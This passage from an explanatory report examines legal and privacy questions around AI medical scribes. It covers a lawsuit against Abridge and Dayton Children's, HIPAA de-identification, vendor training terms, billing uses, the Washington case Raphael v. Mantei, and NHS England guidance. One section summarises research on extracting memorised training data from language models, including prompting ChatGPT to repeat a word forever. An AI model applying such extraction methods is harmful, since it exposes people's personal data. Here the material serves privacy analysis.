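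The complaint also seems to combine two grievances. Doe says nobody told her about the recording, while other parents allegedly knew about the tool but not about the model training. Those parents may have agreed to the recording, but their claims might be easier to handle as a class because Abridge may have treated all the recordings alike, whereas what clinicians said about recording probably varied from visit to visit.

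### Why the case depends more on reuse in Ohio

Ohio is a one-party consent state, so a clinician who takes part in a visit can normally record it without asking anyone. Doe therefore cannot rely on an all-party wiretapping law, as the patients in the Pennsylvania case that O'Brien reported can. Ohio's law does not, however, permit recordings made for a criminal, tortious or otherwise injurious purpose. A hospital that only wanted help with its notes would have a good argument that it had no such purpose, though perhaps a weaker one if it had also agreed to supply training data.

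HIPAA does not let patients sue either. Federal and state officials enforce it, so a patient who wants damages needs another law.

Ohio's law on medical confidentiality looks more promising. In *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999), a hospital had let a law firm search patients' registration forms for people who might qualify for disability benefits that could help pay their hospital bills. The Ohio Supreme Court held that patients can sue a hospital that discloses their confidential medical information to an outsider without authorisation or a legal privilege. The court held in *Menorah Park Center v. Rolston* (2020) that HIPAA does not displace such claims.

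Under *Biddle*, a hospital may disclose information without permission if this serves an interest that outweighs the patient's interest in confidentiality. Sending audio to a company that drafts the doctor's note might meet that standard. Letting the company build products with the audio would be harder to justify, especially as the hospital could have asked the patient for permission.

Doe would also have to show a federal court that the reuse harmed her family. The patient in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) failed to show such harm. He sued after the University of Chicago's hospital gave Google de-identified records to develop prediction software. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him because he had not alleged that Google tried to find out who he was. That ruling does not bind courts in Ohio, and Doe's position is somewhat different because a scribe vendor has to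 receive the original conversation to produce the note. She can object to that disclosure as well as to any later use of de-identified data.

### How a vendor can reuse a recording without asking

If a doctor records a visit with a ten-year-old boy and his mother, the hospital can send the audio to its scribe vendor under a business associate agreement without asking them, because HIPAA allows uses for treatment, payment and the hospital's own operations. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in a New York health law journal, points out that some vendors say their models do not learn from patient data, while others want to use the recordings to improve their systems.

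The agreement generally prevents the vendor from using identifiable information in ways that HIPAA would forbid for the hospital. It can also let the vendor use the information for a few purposes of its own, such as its "proper management and administration". Whether training a model fits any of these categories is debatable. Correcting recurring errors in this hospital's notes looks like part of the hospital's operations, but building a better product for other hospitals looks more like the vendor's own business.

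De-identification lets the vendor avoid this question. HIPAA treats creating de-identified data as one of the hospital's operations, and the hospital can have the vendor do it even if only the vendor will use the result. The contract must give the vendor permission. Abridge's standard *Business Associate Agreement* does so in one short clause, which lets Abridge use patient information "for purposes of de-identification".

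Once the data meets HIPAA's standard for de-identification, HIPAA no longer restricts it and allows the vendor to train models on it, keep it indefinitely or sell it. The hospital does not have to tell the boy's mother, and she has no right under HIPAA to accept the recording but refuse the de-identification. She could ask the hospital for a restriction, but it could usually refuse. Abridge's standard agreement also bars the hospital from accepting any restriction that would put Abridge in breach of the agreement.

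The contracts make the hospital and its clinicians responsible for obtaining any consent the law requires. In the standard agreement, the hospital guarantees that it has obtained the necessary permissions before putting data on Abridge's systems. Abridge's terms for clinicians make them "solely responsible" for patients' consent to the collection, storage and processing of data for the service. That wording does not mention model training. If the law doesn't require consent for training on de-identified data, the hospital could keep its guarantee without asking anyone about training.

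Patients can't enforce the agreement themselves, because it gives rights only to Abridge and its customer. Ending the contract may not remove their data either. One clause requires Abridge to return or destroy patient information when the contract ends, subject to some exceptions. According to the next, this will not be feasible in most cases, and Abridge will keep the information under its terms with users of its consumer apps. This second clause seems intended to cover patients who use Abridge's own app, but it is not clearly limited to them.

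None of this shows what Dayton Children's agreed to, because large hospitals often negotiate their own contracts and Dayton's does not appear to be public. If its contract omitted the de-identification clause, Abridge would have had no permission to create training data from the visits in this way. If the contract included the clause, the hospital could have a good defence under HIPAA but still face a claim under Ohio's confidentiality law.

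### What HIPAA means by de-identified

HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification. Under the safe harbor method, an organisation removes 18 types of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and dates connected with the patient, except for the year. The organisation must also not know of any way the remaining information could identify the patient.

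The alternative is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical training decides whether there is only a "very small" risk that a recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other information the recipient could reasonably obtain. The expert must document the analysis. The regulations do not set a numerical limit for the risk, so two competent experts could disagree about the same data.

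Safe harbor works well for a table of test results, where a hospital can delete the columns with names and dates, but it is much harder to apply to a conversation. The boy's mother might explain that he stopped sleeping after his father, the only vet in town, was in a crash that made the evening news. Software that searches for names and numbers would find nothing to remove, but many people in town could identify the family.

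Software also misses some ordinary identifiers. Suppose a visit contains 20 of them and a program catches each one 99% of the time. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.99²⁰, about 82%, so roughly 18% of transcripts would still contain at least one, or about 18,000 transcripts across 100,000 visits. Human reviewers could find many of the remaining identifiers, but then more people would read the conversations.

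Audio is a further problem because a voice can itself identify a person. The 18 identifiers include "voice prints", and anyone with a recording of a voice can usually make one. The list also ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, which arguably covers a voice even though a vendor might argue that ordinary audio is not a voice print. The boy's voice will change as he grows up, so an old recording may become harder to match to him, but his mother's voice is also on it and will change much less.

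Disguising the voices might remove the accents and hesitations that a speech recognition model needs to learn, so a vendor that wants to train on real audio would probably need an expert's determination. A vendor that wants to improve only the drafting of notes can use transcripts, which contain no voices but still include the details about the vet and the crash.

### Re-identification and memorised data

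Language models have made it easier to identify the speakers in a transcript without names. Tianshi Li tested this in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) on interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published about how professionals use AI. Using widely available models that could search the web, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works and so to their authors.

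Scientists are easier to find than most patients because they publish detailed accounts of their work. But parents of seriously ill children sometimes write about the illness online or raise money for treatment, which could give a model similar material to match. Li's result also means that expert determinations go out of date sooner. An expert who judged the risk very small in 2020 would not have considered a cheap program that can read a transcript and search the web for the family.

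Recordings might also leak through the trained model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. Some of the text it reproduced came from only one document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to extract more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT. They told it to repeat a single word forever, which eventually made it produce memorised text instead.

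A test on medical data was more reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues trained a language model on hospital notes and tried to recover patients' names and conditions from it. Simple methods could not meaningfully do this, though the researchers warned that more sophisticated ones might. The result also may not apply to AI scribes, because BERT mainly analyses text and a scribe needs a model that writes it.

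The practical risk from a scribe is probably lower than the ChatGPT experiment suggests. Doctors usually reach the model through an app that turns a recording into a note, so an outsider would have trouble sending the model thousands of strange requests. If the vendor de-identified the training data properly, the model could leak only what remained. That would be harmless for most families, but the vet's family might still be recognisable.

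### What the vendors' terms say

Some scribe vendors openly claim broader reuse rights than others. The table compares the published terms of Abridge, Microsoft, the hospital software company Altera and iScribe, a smaller vendor.

| Vendor | What it says about reuse | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Abridge | Its standard contract lets it de-identify patient information | Whether clients' recordings train its models |
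| Altera | It may use de-identified client data for any purpose the law allows, including training | Who else might receive the data |
| iScribe | It does not use data to train public language models | Whether it trains private ones |
| Microsoft | It trains its models only on anonymised data | When it deletes that data |

Altera's *Sunrise Thread AI Specific Terms* (2025) are the broadest. They count recordings and transcriptions as client data and let Altera use and disclose that data in de-identified form during the contract and after it ends. The permission covers "any other Altera products and services" as well as the product that made the recording. A family would probably object to some of this, but the terms are clear enough for a hospital's lawyers to see what they are agreeing to.

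iScribe's answer is narrower but harder to interpret. The company says it uses recordings for quality assurance and to understand customers' preferences, and that "no data is returned back to the LLMS", meaning large language models. This seems to rule out training altogether. But its main assurance covers only "public" models, and a patient may care just as much about a private one.

Several of Abridge's statements about patient data are hard to reconcile. In its privacy policy, Abridge tells patients that it processes their data "solely" on their provider's instruction. De-identifying recordings for its own purposes is consistent with this only if the provider's signing of the standard contract counts as an instruction. Abridge is clearer in the terms of its own app, where it claims ownership of de-identified data derived from patients' content and the right to use it for "any lawful business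 purpose".

Abridge's older privacy principles are ambiguous about consent. The company said its research used "de-identified health data or external data sets that are acquired with patient consent". This could mean that patients had consented to the use of both kinds of data, or only to the use of the external data. Sisson read it the first way. On the second reading, Abridge could use de-identified recordings from hospitals without asking anyone.

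Doctors can pass this ambiguity on to their patients. CPCMG's *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)* page tells families, "Patient data is used only to generate documentation for the visit." A few lines later, it says that any research or development uses de-identified data unless someone has given explicit consent. A parent who read only the first sentence would reasonably conclude there was no secondary use. The two statements are consistent only if de-identified data no longer counts as patient data, which is how HIPAA treats it but probably not how most parents think of it.

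### The Abridge and Nvidia models

In June 2026, Abridge launched a platform that includes custom models from the chip company Nvidia and covers insurance claims and nursing as well as note-taking (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*). It is not clear what data the models were trained on. "Custom" might mean that Abridge trained an Nvidia model further on medical conversations, but the word alone does not establish whose conversations they were.

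Abridge had at least one source of training data other than its clients. In a 2020 statement that Sisson found, the company said it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of transcribed conversations from "fully informed and consenting patients". It could have used those conversations again, bought more data or generated artificial conversations. Sisson could not establish whether it also trained new models on recordings from client hospitals, and the company did not respond to a request for comment about this.

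The dates do not rule out the use of recordings from Dayton. The hospital announced its partnership with Abridge in May 2025, 13 months before the launch. A policy of deleting recordings after 30 days would not rule it out either, because the company could make a de-identified copy before deleting the original. But this shows only that Abridge had an opportunity to use the recordings. To prove that it did, Doe's lawyers would need evidence from inside the company, such as a list of the data sets used to train each model.

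The answer would matter in court because improving a product could mean having an engineer listen to one failed recording to fix a fault, or training a model on recordings of every visit. Families who accepted an engineer listening for that purpose might still object to the training.

### Using conversations for billing

Scribes also help hospitals get paid. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient information for payment without asking the patient, so it does not need to de-identify the conversation first. Doctors' notes have always supported bills, so it is debatable whether billing counts as secondary use. But a patient who hears that a recording will "help with the notes" may not realise that billing staff could check the conversation.

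*Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a tool Abridge launched in September that checks hospital claims against bedside conversations before the hospital sends the bill. It is for the staff who decide which diagnoses and codes go on a claim. The tool might detect a heart condition that a patient with pneumonia mentioned but the doctor left out of the note, or a diagnosis on the claim that nothing in the conversation supports.

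Missing diagnoses can be worth a lot of money. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, and some other insurers pay hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, equal to a base rate times a weight for the patient's diagnosis and treatment. A hospital's average weight is its case mix index. Ambience, a rival of Abridge, advertises a 6.5% rise in that index at one health system, Onvida Health (Pennic, 2026, *Ambience Healthcare Launches Care Orchestration Suite to Lift Case Mix Index*).

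For example, a hospital with 10,000 such stays a year, a base rate of $7,000 and an average weight of 1.5 would receive $105 million (10,000 × $7,000 × 1.5). A 6.5% rise in the average weight would add about $6.8 million for the same number of patients.

The rise may mean that the hospital had been underpaid for treating very sick people, that it began to claim for minor conditions that made little difference to patients' care, or that its patients were sicker that year. We can't tell which from the vendor's figure, but it shows why a hospital might want its scribe to do more than save doctors time.

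For patients, the main concern is where the information goes. A casual remark to a nurse about drinking or depression could lead to a diagnosis on a claim, which the insurer would see. A careful doctor might have left the remark out of the note as irrelevant. Software that looks for anything billable is less likely to omit it, though a person still has to approve the claim.

### The case for reuse

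The best argument for training on patients' recordings is that it could make the notes more accurate, particularly for people whose speech software often transcribes incorrectly. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five commercial systems, which on average got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The systems have improved since then, but the researchers' main recommendation, more diverse training data, still makes sense for groups with few recordings in that data.

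Children are such a group, and a vendor is unlikely to learn to transcribe them well from adults' speech alone. In the Dayton announcement, Abridge's chief executive, Shiv Rao, mentioned "fidgety and crying patients" as a challenge for children's doctors. Recordings from a children's hospital would include many such patients. A transcription error about a child's dose or allergy could be dangerous, so families have an interest in the company fixing such errors.

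Recruiting volunteers would produce far less data. Kaiser Permanente's roughly 2.58 million visits with a scribe would come to about 644,000 hours of conversation at 15 minutes each, 64 times the 10,000 hours that Abridge collected from consenting patients. Volunteers also talk differently when they know a recording is for research.

Asking every patient for permission could also make the data less representative. If a hospital saw equal numbers of patients from two language groups, and 60% of one group but only 20% of the other agreed to model training, the second group would supply a quarter of the training data instead of half. If its members refused because they had more reason to distrust hospitals, the model would work worst for them.

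This is a serious objection to relying only on volunteers, but it does not justify a vendor using the reluctant group's recordings anyway. Those patients might prefer a less accurate scribe to losing control of their conversations. Most patients in the New York study did not want the vendor to have their data, although the researchers did not ask whether a more accurate tool would change their minds. The hospital could also try to find out why people refuse, or pay members of the group to take part.

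The people whose speech would be most useful for training are often the easiest to identify. A transcript from an English-speaking boy with asthma could belong to thousands of children, but if his family speaks Pashto and the hospital serves a small city, it could belong to only a few. An expert might decide that the vendor has to remove the family's language or leave out the visit, which would defeat the purpose of collecting the data.

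The contracts also do not ensure that patients from these groups will benefit. Altera's terms allow training but do not require the company to use the data to reduce errors for any particular group. In its comments to the US health department, EPIC (2026) argues that AI worsens health inequities because safeguards and regulation are lacking. If so, more recordings will not be enough unless someone also checks how well the software works for each group. A hospital could do much of this checking with a few hundred recordings from consenting patients, without letting the vendor train on the rest.

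Model training is also difficult to undo. In its older principles, Abridge told users, "You can change your mind", and promised that they could delete their recordings. But deleting a recording does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it, and a vendor that has properly de-identified a transcript may no longer be able to tell whose it was. A child whose mother agreed to the training could object on turning 18, but by then there might be nothing left that the company could find and delete.

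## The Vancouver Clinic case: whether patients can get the recording

In March 2026, an AI scribe recorded Gail Renee Raphael's last appointment with her primary care doctor, a telehealth visit at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. Raphael asked for the recording, the clinic refused, and she went to court. On August 7, in *Raphael v. Mantei*, a Clark County Superior Court judge ruled that the state's health information law gave her no right to it.

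Raphael wanted to use the recording of her visit, whereas the patients suing Sharp and Dayton Children's object that a recording exists. According to Henry, in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Raphael and her doctor had discussed the doctor's unsuccessful attempts to find her a rheumatologist. At the end of the visit, the doctor said she would no longer be Raphael's doctor. The note in the chart would give the doctor's account, while the recording would contain what each of them said.

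Henry's article appeared on the website of the American Medical Association, which had joined Washington's medical and hospital associations in a brief supporting the clinic's position.

### Washington's right of access and its exception

Washington's Uniform Health Care Information Act lets patients examine and copy their health care information, and normally gives providers 15 working days to respond to a written request. *RCW 70.02.010* defines health care information as anything "oral or recorded in any form or medium" that identifies a patient and directly relates to the patient's care. A recording of a medical visit seems to fit this definition easily, so the dispute was about an exception.

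Under Washington's *RCW 70.02.090*, a provider may withhold information gathered and used "solely" for administrative purposes, peer review, quality assurance or litigation. A patient can therefore get her X-ray, but probably not the minutes of a committee that reviewed whether her surgeon made a mistake. Doctors might be less candid in such reviews if patients could read the minutes.

If a provider withholds information because it could injure the patient's health or endanger someone, the law allows the patient to choose another qualified provider to examine it. Patients don't have that option when the provider calls the information administrative, so Raphael could not insist that another doctor listen to the recording for her.

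### The judge's reasoning and the case against it

The clinic argued that the recording, made with Microsoft's DAX, was administrative because it only helped the doctor write the note. The judge agreed, taking "administrative purpose" to mean "for the internal operation or use of an institution" and finding that helping doctors with the time-consuming task of writing up visits met that definition.

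The passages Henry's article quotes from the order rely on the meaning of "administrative purpose". The article also presents the ruling as treating the audio like handwritten notes, but that comparison comes from the medical associations' brief. The associations argued that recordings, like dictation and handwritten notes, are temporary aids to writing the record, and described them as preliminary material that "does not contain a practitioner’s professional judgment".

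The comparison reasonably describes how doctors use the audio. Few patients would expect a copy of the doctor's dictation tape as well as the finished note. But unlike dictation or handwritten notes, the recording contains the patient's own words. It also involves no professional judgment, which makes it useful to a patient who thinks the doctor misjudged what mattered.

Raphael argued that the exception did not cover her recording, and the wording of the law gives her some support. The court's definition of "administrative" is broad enough to cover almost everything a clinic writes, including the chart, because the clinic uses it internally. Patients can still get the chart only because the exception requires that the use be "solely" administrative, and doctors also use the chart to treat people. One could argue that a recording made to produce the chart shares its medical purpose. The clinic's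 best reply is that nobody uses the audio itself to treat patients. The Act is unclear on whether the exception depends on the immediate use of the recording or on the use of the resulting note.

The word "solely" could also matter if the vendor reuses recordings. Microsoft, for example, uses anonymised data from visits to improve its own product, which is not obviously part of a clinic's "internal operation". A patient could therefore argue that a reused recording is not solely administrative. The clinic could reply that better transcription counts as quality assurance, which the exception also covers, or that an anonymised copy no longer identifies the patient and so falls outside the Act. The judge does not appear to have considered this, and it is not known whether anyone reused Raphael's recording.

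### How much the ruling counts

A trial court's ruling decides the dispute between the parties, but other judges do not have to follow it, even in the same county. A published decision from the Washington Court of Appeals would bind trial courts across the state. As of December 2026, there appears to be no report that Raphael appealed. She had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, so the August ruling may not have ended the case in the trial court.

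The ruling will probably influence clinics more than courts. It is one of the first US rulings on AI scribes, and the state medical association publicised it to doctors, so Washington clinics can now cite it to refuse similar requests. Another judge might find the reasoning persuasive, but it is less useful in states whose access laws have no exception for administrative information. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that the dispute could be a sign of more litigation to come.

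### The same question under HIPAA

HIPAA gives patients a separate right to see and copy their records, and it overrides state laws that give them less access. A patient who loses under Washington's law could still have a right to the recording under federal law.

HIPAA protects identifiable health information in any form, including speech, as the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Washington health care privacy toolkit* explains. But patients have a right to see only what is in the "designated record set", which consists of the provider's medical and billing records about them and any other records the provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about patients. That set includes records that a contractor holds for the provider, so a clinic could not refuse access to a recording merely because the audio was on a vendor's server.

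The medical associations told the Washington court that recordings and transcripts are not part of the record under federal law either, because doctors provide care using only the final note. This argument is most convincing when nobody replays the audio and the software deletes it soon after the visit. It is less convincing if a doctor goes back to the recording to check a dose before prescribing, since the doctor is then using it to decide on treatment.

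Whether patients can get the transcript could also depend on whether the hospital uses it for billing. A hospital that checks claims with Abridge's tool is consulting the conversation to decide what to charge for a particular patient's care, so the transcript looks more like part of the billing record. Patients might then have a right to the transcript at that hospital but not at one that uses the same scribe only for notes.

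Patients whose provider refuses to release a recording can complain to the US health department, which has penalised dozens of providers for withholding or delaying records. The department does not appear to have decided whether an AI scribe's audio and transcripts belong to the designated record set.

### Whether the recording still exists

A right to the recording does little for patients if the vendor has already deleted it. Microsoft keeps audio from visits for up to 90 days, so it would normally have deleted a recording from March by the end of June, more than a month before the judge ruled on Raphael's request.

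Washington law may stop the clinic from deleting the recording if the patient asks in time. *RCW 70.02.160* requires a provider to keep existing health care information while a patient's request to see or correct it is pending. The exception that lets a clinic withhold administrative material still describes that material as "health care information", so the duty seems to cover a recording even if the clinic does not have to hand it over. A patient could therefore stop the deletion but never hear the recording. It is less clear whether a request is still pending once the clinic has refused it and the patient has gone to court.

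If a patient asks for the recording after it is gone, Washington's statutory rules for answering requests only require the clinic to say that it does not exist. A provider that does not hold a record must also name any other health care provider it knows has it, but the rules do not mention software companies.

A ruling for Raphael might have led some clinics to delete audio sooner. If patients could demand any recording that still existed, a clinic that disliked such requests could have the software erase each recording as soon as the doctor signed the note, leaving patients with nothing to request.

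### The case for deleting quickly

Deleting the audio protects patients because hackers can no longer steal it and other people's lawyers can no longer obtain it. In *AI scribes and BC privacy law*, British Columbia's privacy regulator, the OIPC, instructs organisations to delete voice recordings after transcription.

The length of time a clinic keeps recordings greatly affects how many a hacker could steal. A clinic that records 40,000 visits a year has about 3,300 recordings at any time if it deletes them after 30 days, but eventually has 240,000 if it keeps them for six years. Most would be of patients who have no dispute with their doctor and nothing to gain from the clinic keeping the recordings.

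Lawyers and prosecutors could also demand any recordings the clinic had not deleted. In a custody case, a father might want to know what his ex-wife told her doctor about her drinking, and the recording could contain remarks that the doctor left out of the note. Washington requires a lawyer to notify the patient before demanding health information from a provider, so the mother could ask a judge to block or limit the demand. But she would have to act quickly and might need to pay for a lawyer.

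Many patients in the New York study worried about the legal risks of mentioning illegal activity. A doctor can also better reassure such patients if the recording will be deleted in a few days, although the note and perhaps the transcript will remain.

### The case for keeping the audio

Without the audio, it is hard to prove that a note is wrong. Suppose a patient mentions chest pain, the scribe leaves it out of the draft, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. Six weeks later the patient has a heart attack. The note would suggest that the patient never raised the symptom, and the only other evidence would be the patient's and doctor's memories of the visit.

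Omissions like this may be common. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), a researcher named Topaz said that about half of the problems patients raised were left out of the record, even when human clinicians wrote it. Many of those omissions were probably harmless, since doctors are supposed to leave out trivial complaints. But a patient can't show that an omission mattered without first showing what was said.

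Washington patients can ask a provider to correct their records, and one reason the legislature gave for letting patients see them was so that inaccurate or incomplete information could be corrected. A patient who disputes a note but cannot hear the recording has to rely on the doctor to check the note. The doctor may do so honestly, but has an interest in the result if a mistake could lead to a complaint.

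The audio can also protect doctors. If Raphael's doctor had explained the withdrawal carefully and offered to help her find another doctor, the recording would be the best proof. A clinic that could keep recordings that helped its doctors and delete the rest would have an unfair advantage, so it should choose one retention period for all recordings.

Deleting the audio also makes consent harder to prove. Washington generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. One person can obtain that consent by announcing the recording to the others, but the announcement must also be recorded. A clinic that relies on such an announcement and then deletes the audio loses its proof and would have to rely on a statement in the chart, like the one Saucedo says is false in the case against Sharp. A clinic could avoid this by keeping only the few seconds in which the patient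 agrees, though the clip might still contain the patient's name and voice.

### Using a recording in court

The ruling against Raphael concerned a patient's request for her own information. It did not decide whether a patient who sues for malpractice can get the recording through discovery, the process in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Henry reports that the medical associations also wanted to protect these recordings from discovery, but a document that is exempt from access requests is not automatically privileged in a lawsuit. A clinic might therefore be entitled to refuse a patient who asks for the recording, but have to give it to her once she sues. That would give a reason to sue to some patients who might only have wanted to check what was said.

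Discovery is a poor substitute for access because the recording may be deleted before the patient sues. Washington patients generally have three years to sue for malpractice, but Microsoft deletes recordings within 90 days. Courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence knowing a lawsuit is likely, but a routine deletion months before anyone complained would usually be easy to defend.

The Washington Medical Commission's *Retention of Medical Records* (2017) advises doctors to keep a patient's records indefinitely if they have reason to believe there were problems with the care or that the patient may be involved in litigation. The guidance predates the widespread use of AI scribes and applies to medical records. If recordings are only administrative, as the judge found, a doctor could follow the guidance and still let the software delete the audio of a visit where there were problems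 with the care.

A clinic could reduce the conflict by deleting recordings after 30 days unless the patient asks it to keep one. Most audio would be gone quickly, and a patient who found a mistake in the note would have a month to ask the clinic to keep the recording. The clinic could also let a second doctor compare the recording with the note without releasing a copy. Washington already allows this kind of review for some other information that providers withhold. Either arrangement would work only if patients knew about the recording and the deadline, and a patient whose illness was discovered after two months would still be too late.

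Patients could also record visits themselves, though in Washington the doctor would have to agree. A doctor who is already recording the visit with a scribe would have trouble explaining why the patient should not have a recording too, though some doctors might worry that the patient would post it online. The patient would be responsible for keeping the recording safe, and anyone with access to the patient's phone might be able to play it.

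## England and Australia: two other legal routes to the same tool

If Gail Raphael had seen her doctor in England, she could probably have obtained her recording, provided it still existed. Patients there have a right to copies of the information a clinic holds about them. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the health service's main guidance on privacy and AI scribes, applies that right to the audio and transcript as well as the note. Once a patient asks, the clinic must pause deletion and has a month to respond.

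In England, doctors have to tell patients about the scribe but do not need their permission to record them. In Australia, the regulator of health professionals expects doctors to ask, and in most states and territories a doctor who secretly records a patient may be committing a crime.

### Why an English doctor does not have to ask

Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of several. NHS organisations usually rely on another, the performance of a public task, because treating patients is their job. Health data also needs a second justification, such as the provision of health care.

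The law has a good reason not to require consent here. Consent under the UK GDPR must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. A GP surgery has to keep notes on the patients it treats, so it could not honour a patient's refusal or withdrawal of consent to note-keeping. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also warns public bodies that people may not feel free to refuse them.

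This reasoning fits the written note better than the scribe's audio recording. A surgery must keep a record of the visit but does not have to record the audio, and the doctor can still treat a patient who refuses a recording, so consent would be a workable legal basis for it. The NHS guidance, which the ICO reviewed, nevertheless relies on public task and leaves the patient's right to refuse mainly to a different area of law.

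### Implied consent and the right to refuse

That other area is the duty of confidentiality, which English judges developed long before data protection law existed. A doctor who learns something in confidence may normally pass it on only if the patient consents, the law requires it or the public interest outweighs the patient's privacy. Sending audio to a vendor is a way of passing it on, and NHS England considers implied consent sufficient when the scribe is used for that patient's own care.

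Implied consent depends on what the patient could reasonably expect. Someone who watches a doctor type expects the doctor to keep notes, but NHS England does not think patients can be expected to know about scribes yet. Doctors must therefore tell them at the start of the session. Posters and website notices are meant only to supplement what the doctor says. A doctor who says nothing about the scribe would have trouble arguing that the patient gave implied consent to it, even though the surgery would still have public task as its lawful basis under the UK GDPR.

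Patients can refuse under either body of law, with different results. Suppose a woman is ten minutes into an appointment when she asks her doctor to turn off the scribe. Under the duty of confidentiality this is "dissent", and the doctor has to stop using the scribe, but dissent doesn't apply to what it has already recorded. To challenge the storage of those ten minutes, she would have to object under the UK GDPR, and the surgery could override her objection if it had "compelling legitimate grounds" that outweighed her rights.

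She could also ask the surgery to restrict its use of the recording while it considers her objection. That would stop the surgery from deleting the recording in the meantime, though she may want it deleted.

NHS England tells doctors to explain how refusing might affect the patient's care, for example by leaving less time to talk. This information is relevant and may be true, but a patient could hear it as pressure, much as Gerke and Simon's hypothetical patient did when the doctor mentioned depending on the tool.

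### What the suggested script leaves out

The NHS guidance includes wording that doctors can adapt. In it, the doctor tells the patient that a tool will record the conversation and take notes, that the doctor will check the notes, and that the tool makes no decisions about care. The doctor also says that the recording will be deleted after the check and that the privacy notice has more information.

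The script never mentions that the patient can refuse. Surgeries must make patients aware of their right to object, but they may do so in writing. "I will be using an ambient scribe" sounds like an announcement to a patient who has not read the privacy notice. The omission is serious because the system treats silence as agreement, and silence from someone who does not know they can refuse is weak evidence of agreement.

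Surgeries may also need to edit the standard promise about deletion. In the section for data protection staff, NHS England says only that the recording and transcript "could be deleted" after the doctor approves the summary, and it allows surgeries to keep them longer to monitor the tool's accuracy. A surgery whose vendor keeps audio for 90 days could not truthfully make the standard promise.

Most people in England want doctors to go further than the guidance. Healthwatch, the official patient watchdog, commissioned a nationally representative poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. In Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), 81% wanted professionals to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent before using it. Another 11% wanted to be able to opt out rather than give consent at every appointment, which is closer to the current rule.

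The poll also supports one of the New York study's findings with a much larger and more representative sample. It found that 48% of adults were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 29% were comfortable with one in discussions of sexual health, 28% in discussions of mental health and 23% in discussions of domestic abuse.

Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Most of their doctors probably had no scribe, but some may have used one without mentioning it. One patient told Healthwatch they felt "violated" when they learned after their appointment that a scribe had been used. The surgery had stated on its website that patients could opt out, but nobody mentioned this at the appointment.

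Some GPs may be following a stricter rule than the current one. Wessex LMCs' *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), a summary for GPs' local representative committees, stated that "Consent must be explicit and informed". By the following April, Digital Health News' *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) was reporting as a key message of the new guidance that explicit consent is not required. A surgery that still asks every patient is doing more than it has to, though most patients want to be asked.

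The rule may loosen further. NHS England expects that, as scribes become familiar, doctors may not need to mention them at every visit to patients who already know about them. That would save time, but a patient who accepted the scribe at a visit about a sore knee might not remember it when a later conversation turned to an abusive partner.

### Training on English patients' recordings

The guidance on scribes tells NHS organisations to ensure that vendors do not use patient data "for purposes beyond the care of the individual", but it does not cover the training of new AI products. A vendor that decides for itself how to use the data may become a joint controller, sharing legal responsibility with the surgery instead of just following instructions.

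NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance deals with training more directly. It classes training as a purpose beyond individual care because it benefits future patients, so the implied consent that covers the note does not cover it. If the developer could identify patients from the data, there are two main ways to satisfy the duty of confidentiality:

- The patients give explicit consent.
- The developer obtains approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which lifts the duty of confidentiality for a specific use.

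NHS England thinks explicit consent is likely to be impractical because training needs data from so many patients, which makes section 251 the more realistic option. The developer applies to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers whether the project is in the public interest and whether it needs each piece of information. Approved projects must normally leave out patients who have registered a national data opt-out, a general refusal to let the NHS use their confidential information for research and planning.

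Section 251 therefore allows training without asking each patient, as HIPAA does for de-identified data. But an outside committee has to examine the English project, while an American hospital and its vendor can agree to the training in a contract that patients never see.

Neither consent nor section 251 is necessary if the data is truly anonymous. In *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics* (1999), a company wanted to buy prescription data from pharmacists with the patients' names removed. The Court of Appeal held that the pharmacists would not breach confidentiality by supplying it. A scribe vendor could make the same argument about anonymous transcripts.

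But removing names may not be enough to make a transcript anonymous. NHS England gives the example of a very young patient with a rare disease in a known local area, whom someone might recognise from the news. It tells organisations to treat such a record as personal data. The family of the town's only vet would be in much the same position. Their transcript might pass HIPAA's safe harbor test if the vendor did not realise that the details identified them, but it would probably fail the English test.

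The vendor would also need the surgery's permission to make the anonymous copy, because anonymising a transcript means processing the identifiable one. A vendor that works on the surgery's instructions cannot do this for its own benefit unless those instructions allow it.

### The NHS warning about non-compliant scribes

These rules help patients only if doctors choose products that follow them. In June 2025, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to NHS organisations telling them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with vendors that did not meet its standards, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. He warned of risks to clinical safety, data protection breaches and financial exposure.

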